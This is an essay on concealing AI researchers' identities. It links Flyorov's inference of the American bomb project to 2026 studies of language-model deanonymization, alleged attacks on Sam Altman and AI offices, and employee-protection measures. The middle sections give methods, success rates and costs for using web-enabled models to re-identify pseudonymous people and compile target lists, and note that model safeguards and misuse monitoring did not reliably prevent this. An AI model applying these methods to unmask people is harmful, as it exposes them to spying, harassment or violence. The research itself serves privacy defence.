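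Accounts differ on what Flyorov found missing. According to a 1995 article in The New York Review of Books about the historian David Holloway's work, it was papers on the subject. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, relays a claim that the Soviets drew their conclusion partly from the lack of American response to the discovery Flyorov had helped make. The blog adds that Americans had another reason not to respond, since the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Hitler. According to Meer's *The development of the Soviet atomic bomb*, Flyorov told Stalin that many eminent physicists had stopped publishing.

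Missing papers on a subject suggest that somebody has a secret project. Missing names also suggest who is working on it, so the difference matters to anyone who wants to hide staff. The evidence that Flyorov noticed missing papers is stronger than the evidence for the popular story that he noticed missing names.

The silence was publicly known even during the war. TIME reported that American scientific journals had adopted "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because it had so little to print.

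### How much the letter mattered

Flyorov warned Stalin in a letter that once the West had a bomb, there would be no time to decide who was to blame for abandoning the work in the Soviet Union. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. It is also unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference, according to the New York Review of Books.

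Soviet spies had already supplied better evidence. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which summarises Holloway's research, a spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. The next month, Moscow received a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says the Soviet government did nothing at first because German troops were advancing on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the report was a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, only after further intelligence arrived about German work on a bomb. He made it a crash programme after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

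In some Russian accounts, the decisive letter was instead another one Flyorov wrote, to the government official Sergei Kaftanov. National pride may affect such judgements. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), describes a "bitter dispute" in Russia over whether scientists or spies deserved more of the credit for Soviet nuclear weapons. The story of a physicist deducing the American project from library journals favours the scientists. On the evidence Holloway gives, the letter probably mattered less than the spies.

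### What the silence hid

Flyorov could infer that a programme existed, but he could not learn its results. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for controlling the reaction in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to keep it secret. Later that year German scientists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned instead to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

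Breit's system also concealed how the work was divided. A reader of old journals could guess that Fermi was involved, because he had been publishing on fission until then, but could not tell that he and a graduate student had measured carbon.

However, withholding papers did not stop leaks from people who already had access to the work. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who joined the American laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944, gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb.

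No one could withdraw what physicists had already published, either. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, had published a method for calculating how much material a chain reaction needs. He later wrote that he had wondered whether he should publish it. According to Holloway, two Soviet physicists used his paper to work out that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium.

Flyorov's story, which people often tell as a warning that secrecy gives itself away, is about discovering that a secret program existed. Most AI developers don't hide their existence. Safe Superintelligence announced its own founding, so an adversary doesn't need to study gaps in the literature to know that it exists. AI developers mainly want to hide their methods and who works on them, which the American physicists managed to hide from Germany. But if a well-known company's researchers all stopped publishing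 on one subject while continuing to publish on others, competitors might guess that the company had found something valuable there.

### Scientists in Anthropic's interviews

Flyorov had to search the journals himself, but a language model with web access can now do much of this kind of work. In December 2025 Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews, conducted by an AI system, about how people use AI at work. Of these, 125 were with scientists. Anthropic removed some details that might have identified the participants.

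Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, tested whether language models could re-identify the scientists anyway (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026). She picked out the 24 transcripts in which a scientist seemed to discuss published work. A model then searched the web for papers that matched the description and rated its confidence in each. It was very confident in its matches for seven transcripts. Li checked these by hand and accepted six, a quarter of the 24. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

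A matching paper doesn't always identify one person, since a paper with eight authors leaves eight candidates. But some of the matches were theses, which have only one author. Li also had no list of correct answers to check her matches against, so her count depends on her own judgement.

In the seventh case, the scientist was probably describing an unpublished paper. The model instead found earlier papers by overlapping groups of authors whose work was heading in the same direction. Li didn't count this as a success, but she expected that someone could probably identify the scientist, especially once the new paper came out. A transcript that is safe today may therefore become identifiable once related papers are published.

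Li told Anthropic about her findings the day after the release. She suggested taking the transcripts down, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts and had been told to leave out identifying details if they wanted to remain anonymous. It called its own editing "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified the dataset's description, but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. Li objected that participants might reasonably have expected more protection, because the AI interviewer had told the general workforce group that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them.

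Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues, doubted their own technical skills or described uses of AI that might break their employer's rules. Such remarks could embarrass the speaker and would help a spy looking for someone to pressure.

### Matching nicknames to real people

A month after Li's study, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger set of tests. It measured success by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the program's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of all the people it could have found that it finds. A program that names ten people out of 100 and gets nine right has a precision of 90 per cent and a recall of 9 per cent.

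For one test they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave a model with web access a summary of what each user had written. They knew who the users were, so they could check every answer. They also ran their program on 33 of the scientists' transcripts, but had to judge those matches by hand, as Li had.

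| Test | People tried | Correct | Wrong or unconfirmed | Precision | Recall | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, scientists' interviews | 24 | 6 | 1 | 86% | 25% | Under $0.50 |
| Lermen and colleagues, scientists' interviews | 33 | 9 | 2 | 82% | 27% | $1–4 |
| Lermen and colleagues, Hacker News | 338 | 226 | 25 | 90% | 67% | $1–4 |

The recall figures in the two interview tests cover only scientists who had talked about past research. Li identified about 5 per cent of all 125 scientists, and Lermen and colleagues identified about 7 per cent.

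A spy looking for a hidden employee might know her name and career, and want to find the nickname under which she discusses her current job. Lermen and colleagues tested this kind of search with 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Language models summarised what each account revealed, picked out similar profiles and judged whether they belonged to the same person. When the program was set so that 99 per cent of its matches were correct, it found 45 per cent of the matching accounts. An older method, which compared fixed lists of facts such as cities, employers and programming languages, found 0.1 per cent.

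A larger pool of accounts protected people surprisingly little. At a precision of 90 per cent, recall fell from 68 per cent among 1,000 accounts to 55 per cent among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues estimate that recall would still be about 45 per cent among a million accounts, though nobody has tested this.

Switching to a new username also gave limited protection. Lermen and colleagues split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later set, with a year's gap between them, and treated each set as a separate account. The program correctly matched the two accounts for about a third of the users, and 99 per cent of the matches it made were right. A researcher who abandons an old account when she joins a secretive company may therefore give herself away by writing about the same interests under a new one.

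Writing less protected people much more. In a test that used only the films Reddit users had discussed, the program found 3 per cent of people whose two sets of comments shared one film, but 48 per cent of those whose sets shared ten or more. In both cases, 90 per cent of the matches it made were correct.

### Later results and reasons for caution

Others have since tried to identify the speakers in all 1,250 of Anthropic's transcripts. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (May 2026) followed Li's approach and found 53 transcripts, about 4 per cent, with evidence that pointed to one person or a small group. It used these to test whether rewriting a transcript can protect the speaker. *AgentDoxx* (October 2026) initially obtained a name for 61 transcripts. For another 60, the model found only Anthropic's dataset, but a second attempt produced a name for 11 of them. These names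 still needed checking, because the model can suggest different people each time it searches.

People who want to stay hidden would probably be identified less often than the Hacker News users were. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that users who link to their LinkedIn profiles have little reason to be careful about what else they reveal. The experimenters also kept employers and universities in the summaries, but a company that hides its staff would ask them to withhold both. The models may have seen some of the posts during training, although they did better when allowed to reason for longer, so memory can't explain all of their success. In an earlier test that Lermen and colleagues cite, even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

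Lermen and colleagues expect precision to hold up better than recall outside the laboratory. But in their main tests, everyone the program looked for was somewhere in the pool. A spy who searches a forum for the 50 employees of a small company would be examining accounts that nearly all belong to other people. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this situation:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

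Here π is the share of accounts whose owners are on the spy's list of possible employees. Among those accounts, R is the share that the program matches to the right person, and W is the share it matches to the wrong person. Among accounts whose owners aren't on the list, F is the share that the program matches to someone on it.

Suppose that R is 50 per cent and that W and F are both 5 per cent:

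| Accounts whose owners are on the list | Precision |
|---|---|
| All of them | 91% |
| One in 10 | 50% |
| One in 100 | 9% |

The same program is therefore reliable in the first case and nearly useless in the last. The spy can respond by accepting only the surest matches. Lermen and colleagues calculate that their program could still find 9 per cent of people at a precision of 90 per cent, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. To do so, it could make no more than about one false match for every million accounts without a match. They tested only 5,000 such accounts, so the true precision could be far lower.

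### Old papers and sudden gaps

The experiments show how much old material can help someone work out who has joined a secretive AI developer, though they didn't test whether anyone can do so. If Tamsin Orrell, the invented specialist in machine failures, had joined a company that hid its staff, the company could hide only where she had gone. Her thesis, three papers and contributions to free software would still be online, and her former co-authors would still list the papers they wrote with her on their own websites. Even if she persuaded her university to delete her old staff page, an archive might have kept a copy.

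If she stopped publishing, that would itself be a clue, though a weak one, because researchers also stop when they fall ill, have children, become managers or take jobs that don't involve writing papers. Suppose 1,000 people have published on training large models. A secretive developer hires ten of them, and all ten stop publishing. Of the other 990, a tenth, or 99, stop for unrelated reasons. Someone who has stopped publishing then has a 10 in 109, or about 9 per cent, chance of working for the developer, compared with 1 per cent for the whole group.

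A second clue can make the guess much stronger. Suppose six of the ten hires had once written a paper with the company's founder, but only three of the 99 other people who went quiet had done so. The chance that a former co-author who went quiet is one of the hires would then be six in nine, or 67 per cent.

The company could remove the first clue by letting its researchers publish on unrelated subjects. The spy would then have to consider every former co-author of the founder, including those who had never stopped publishing. If 3 per cent of the other 990 are co-authors, there would be about 36 in all. Six of them work at the company, so the chance that any given co-author works there would fall to 17 per cent.

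When a single AI developer stops its staff from publishing, they are easier to identify than the physicists were, because their former colleagues elsewhere keep publishing. Breit's committee covered a whole subject in the United States, so everyone working on fission there disappeared from the journals together.

### Why newcomers are easier to hide

A recruit who has never published isn't among the 1,000 people in the example, so nobody can notice her silence. A company such as Safe Superintelligence, which reportedly prefers little-known recruits, can therefore hide its staff more easily than one that hires famous professors. Newcomers can still leave traces, such as a thesis or years of forum posts under a nickname, and the tests on Reddit suggest that the posts could be a considerable risk.

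Szilard recognised in 1940 that secrecy was hardest on physicists who had not yet made a name. He told the American government's uranium committee that they should not have to give up publishing without compensation, and suggested a fund to supplement their salaries. The committee did almost nothing. Breit offered recognition instead, promising to publish withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Many of the papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium, came out in April 1946, according to APS News (2024).

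Fermi, who had won a Nobel Prize before the war, could wait for his credit more easily than a graduate student such as Anderson. An AI developer that copied Breit's promise would have to keep it for employees who might leave within two years.

### Making a target list more expensive

Concealment can be worthwhile even if it sometimes fails. An adversary with a limited budget may give up or choose another company if compiling a target list takes too much work. Most pseudonymous account holders have relied on this protection. A skilled investigator could have identified many of them, but few were worth several hours of work.

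Language models weaken this argument by making each search cheap. Suppose an investigator needs three hours per account and costs $50 an hour. Examining 2,000 accounts would take 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work, and cost $300,000. At $4 per account, the upper end of Lermen and colleagues' range, a program could examine them all for $8,000. The cost of profiling people for phishing has already fallen sharply in the same way.

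Cheaper searching matters least to a state intelligence service, for which $300,000 was never a serious obstacle if the target was worth millions. It matters more to criminals and small extremist groups, whom concealment used to stop because they couldn't have hired an investigator for three years. Lermen and colleagues warn that hostile groups could identify important employees and build online relationships with them to exploit later.

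Mistakes still increase an adversary's risk of being reported, because they require more approaches. If one person in 20 reports an approach, as in the earlier example of the long contributor list, a spy who wants to reach five real employees runs about a 25 per cent risk of a report with a list that is 91 per cent correct, and a 94 per cent risk with one that is 9 per cent correct. A violent opponent of AI who only wants to hurt someone from a particular company has less to fear from errors, but people wrongly identified as employees may be harmed.

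The best remaining argument for concealment is therefore that it makes target lists less accurate. A program can search a million pages for a few dollars, but if a researcher has never mentioned her employer or her work online, the program has to guess. This protection depends on how much the individual has written, so a company can't provide it just by keeping names off its website. It is also temporary, because better models can search old posts again and new papers may supply the missing information. But temporary secrecy can be enough, as it was for the physicists, who kept the German project on the wrong path by withholding the figure for carbon for a few years.

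Websites could slow such searches by limiting how much data anyone can download, and AI companies could monitor their models for misuse. Lermen and colleagues doubt that monitoring would work, because summarising a profile or comparing two texts looks like ordinary use. Li also found that existing safeguards didn't reliably prevent re-identification.

A company could use the same cheap searches to find out which of its staff are easy to identify. But if it ran the searches itself, it would learn the pseudonyms its staff use to complain about it, and perhaps who signed an open letter anonymously. An outside firm could run the searches for employees who ask for them and give the results only to those employees.

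## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and the rules on company logos

A target's address matters more to a violent opponent of AI than what the target has access to. On 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly attacked Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

Three days later, an FBI agent set out the federal allegations in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). According to the agent's sworn statement, at about 3:37 a.m. the man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and he fled. At about 5 a.m. he arrived at the headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document about AI.

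State prosecutors charged the man with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard at the house, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in May and faces 19 years to life in prison if convicted, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). Separate federal charges carry up to 20 years for damaging property with explosives and up to 10 for possessing an unregistered firearm, which in American law includes firebombs.

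His public defender blames a mental health crisis and says prosecutors have charged him excessively. In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At a preliminary hearing, a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

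Two days after the fire, two other people allegedly fired a gun outside Altman's home. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, citing a New York Post report, wrote that they and the suspect in the fire had pleaded not guilty. The article gave no motive for the shooting, so it would be premature to blame opposition to AI.

### A list of leaders and investors

Villalobos describes the document as a three-part text that the suspect apparently wrote. It gave names and addresses for investors and for people who appeared to run AI companies or sit on their boards. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) refers to names and addresses that "purported to belong" to chief executives and investors. Neither source confirms that the addresses were correct. Prosecutors say the document encouraged others to pursue the people it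 named, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026).

If the allegations are true, this was literally a target list. It required much less research than the lists a spy would want. Zegart and Johnston had to count papers to find DeepSeek's most important people, but anyone can find out who runs an AI company. The authorities have not disclosed where the addresses came from, and nothing in the complaint suggests that the suspect used a contributor list or a staff profile.

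As far as is known, everyone on the list was a leader or an investor, so hiding the names of ordinary researchers would not have kept any of them off it. The case therefore can't show whether violent opponents of AI also look for less famous employees.

The people on the list may be unable to make their addresses private again. On the day of the attack, the suspect apparently emailed a similar version of the document to people at his former college. If that version included the addresses, deleting them from the website where he found them would not remove them from the recipients' inboxes.

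Ordinary staff have more reason to worry about what allegedly happened at the headquarters than about the attack on Altman's home. A threat to kill anyone inside a building includes its engineers, cleaners and receptionists, and a person can make it without knowing their names. Guards limited the harm at both places. Some put out the fire at Altman's gate, and others confronted the man outside the office.

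### Threats to ordinary employees

Other reported threats have also targeted companies or their staff in general. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside their offices because it believed a man formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI wanted to hurt them, Wired reported. San Francisco police have since responded to several threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to records described in The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*.

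| When | What allegedly happened at or to Anthropic | What the person had to know |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2026 | A man followed an employee into the lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" | The office address and the executive's name |
| April 2026 | A man who had applied for a job under a false name threatened employees' children | The company's name |
| June 2026 | A man who wanted a refund threatened to come to the office with a pistol | The company's name |

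The man in the first row said he was there to warn someone, so he may not have been making a threat. The man in the second row said he had no desire to hurt anyone, and police made no arrest. None of the three needed to know an ordinary employee's name.

The Wall Street Journal also reports that online threats against AI chiefs and data centres grew sevenfold between late February and May 2026, then declined somewhat in June. The figures come from Liferaft, which sells monitoring of such threats, and don't cover ordinary employees. There appears to be no publicly known case of an opponent of AI publishing a non-executive researcher's home address. This is only mildly reassuring, because a victim would have good reason to keep quiet.

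### Rules on logos and badges

During the November 2025 alert, OpenAI told staff to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. By October 2026, its training about spies included the advice on clothing. *OpenAI провежда обучение за разпознаване на шпиони, включително съблазнителки*, 24 Chasa's Bulgarian account of a Wall Street Journal report, also lists using screen protectors on public transport and wiping whiteboards after meetings. World Journal reports that Anthropic has almost completely banned staff from using branded goods and reminds them to hide their badges outside the office.

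A networking site lets people search for a company's employees, but a logo on someone in a café shows strangers where that person works. A spy could then sit close enough to overhear them, and someone angry at the company could shout at them. A badge that also shows a name is worse, because a stranger can use it to look up more about the wearer later.

Visible brands attract hostility. Corgi, an AI insurance company with about 200 employees, runs a café in San Francisco, and its chief executive told The Wall Street Journal that passers-by stop outside every day to shout or curse. Someone also vandalised the company's free shuttle bus. Nabih Numair, a security professional in Silicon Valley, told the newspaper that AI companies increasingly discourage staff from wearing logos because of the risk of targeted attacks, particularly in unfamiliar areas.

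Hiding logos helps much less near the office. In 2024, guards at a building in San Francisco's Mission district refused to say whether it belonged to OpenAI, but the owner of a nearby spa told them she knew it did, according to The San Francisco Standard's *The weird vibe at OpenAI’s office, where secret security guards roam* (2024). Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026) described protesters standing outside Anthropic's headquarters in July 2026 while workers walked in and out. The group wanted a pause in AI training and planned to return every day until the company met its demands. Nothing suggests that the protesters meant anyone harm, but a violent person could have watched workers come and go in the same way.

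Some of these protests are meant for employees. In March 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, activists wrote messages on the pavement outside its office asking staff whether it was time to resign. People who want to persuade researchers need some way to reach them, and they can do so outside an office without anyone's name being revealed.

The rules on logos protect employees from people who come across them by chance, and do their careers almost no harm. An employee who wears a plain jacket can still put her employer on her CV, which she couldn't do under the policies that Apple and Safe Superintelligence reportedly adopted. But someone who has decided to look for her can still use her networking profile, the property records that show who owns her home, and the data brokers that collect and sell personal information.

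Rules on company logos also offer no protection against colleagues, as a case at OpenAI suggests. On 30 September 2026, the company's security team found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that the company used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with illegally intercepting conversations. They also allege that he planned to hide more devices and had inquired about meeting rooms and calendars, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

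The engineer's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and denied any foreign involvement. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, according to NDTV Profit. Companies need other measures against insiders. Those Anthropic announced in the spring of 2025 included searching its offices for hidden devices and setting permissions for each role, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*.

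### Who gets a bodyguard

Companies can also pay guards to protect people whose names and homes are already known. According to World Journal, Anthropic said in its application to sell shares to the public that it had spent $2.7 million on "personal security services" for staff, including Dario Amodei. This figure is second-hand, and World Journal doesn't state what period it covers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reported that the application became public on 26 October 2026.

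Other technology companies spend similar amounts on protecting executives. The Wall Street Journal reports that in 2025 Palantir spent nearly $3 million, Salesforce spent about $4 million, and Oracle spent $5.6 million, most of it on security at the home of its co-founder Larry Ellison. According to an Equilar analysis of company filings cited by the Journal, 38.1 per cent of technology companies in the S&P 500 disclosed such spending in 2025, up from 26.8 per cent in 2021.

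Personal protection on this scale can cover only a few people. If a guard costs $50 an hour, keeping one on duty around the clock costs about $438,000 a year, so $2.7 million would keep six on duty. The same sum would come to about $485 for each of the 5,567 people LinkedIn showed at Anthropic in July. One Anthropic security employee wrote online that his job in 2025 was to protect Amodei but soon expanded to include founders, other top executives and their families.

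Other employees mainly benefit from security at the office and from the company's attempts to identify dangerous people early. Anthropic told the newspaper that it has had round-the-clock security since 2024 and tracks people whose behaviour worries it. It was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to the police.

### Removing the address or the employer

An employee without a bodyguard at home can try to make her home harder to find. An attacker who chooses her from a public list and goes to her house has to learn that she works for the company and then where she lives. She can withhold these facts by hiding who employs her and removing her address from public sources.

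Suppose that outsiders can identify 1,000 of a company's employees and find home addresses for 800 of them. The company could hide 90 per cent of the names or remove 90 per cent of the addresses:

| | Employees with a known name and address | Chance of finding the home of one particular employee whose name is already known |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 800 | 80% |
| Hide 90% of names | 80 | 80% |
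| Remove 90% of addresses | 80 | 8% |

An attacker who would hurt anyone from the company still has 80 homes to choose from under either policy. But removing addresses, unlike hiding names, also protects people whose employer is already public, such as researchers who have signed papers or spoken to the press. These are the people an attacker is most likely to have heard of.

Hiding a home address also harms a researcher's career much less. No journal, future employer or immigration official needs her address to appear online, and she can still keep her name on a system card and sign an open letter with her job title. Journalists and creditors sometimes have good reasons to look up who owns a house, so removing everyone's property records would harm the public, but those reasons rarely apply to an engineer's flat.

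Some American laws protect judges' home addresses without hiding their names or courts. In July 2020 a lawyer who had once had a case before Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, went to her home, killed her son Daniel and wounded her husband. New Jersey then gave judges, prosecutors and police officers the right to have their home addresses removed from websites, and Congress passed a similar law for federal judges in 2022. Peru hid the names of judges in terrorism trials in the 1990s, but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in 1999 that this violated the defendants' rights because they couldn't know who was judging them. AI researchers don't have a judge's power over individuals, but knowing their names also helps the public decide whose claims to trust.

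Removing an address from every site is harder than the example assumes. In a 2024 test by Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, even requests made by hand removed only about 70 per cent of listings on people-search websites. If ten sites list an address and each request independently has a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance of removing all ten listings is about 3 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require each request to succeed about 99 per cent of the time. One remaining listing is enough for a determined attacker, although a careless one may give up after checking two sites.

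California has made the task easier by requiring registered data brokers, since August 2026, to act on deletion requests that residents submit through a single state website. The law doesn't cover information from government records, such as property deeds. People can buy a home through a trust or company that doesn't bear their name, but this costs money and helps little if an older deed is already public. Many young engineers rent, so they don't appear in property records.

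The employer should include everyone in the household, because a listing for a researcher's husband also reveals her address. If a removal service costs $250 a year per household, covering all 5,567 people on LinkedIn would cost about $1.4 million, roughly half of what Anthropic reportedly spent on personal security. Researchers can also check their own websites for old CVs, some of which still show a home address.

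None of this protects someone whose house is already well known, or an employee whom an attacker follows home from the office. Altman tried a different approach after the attack and published a photograph of his husband and young son, hoping it would discourage someone else from throwing a firebomb at their house.
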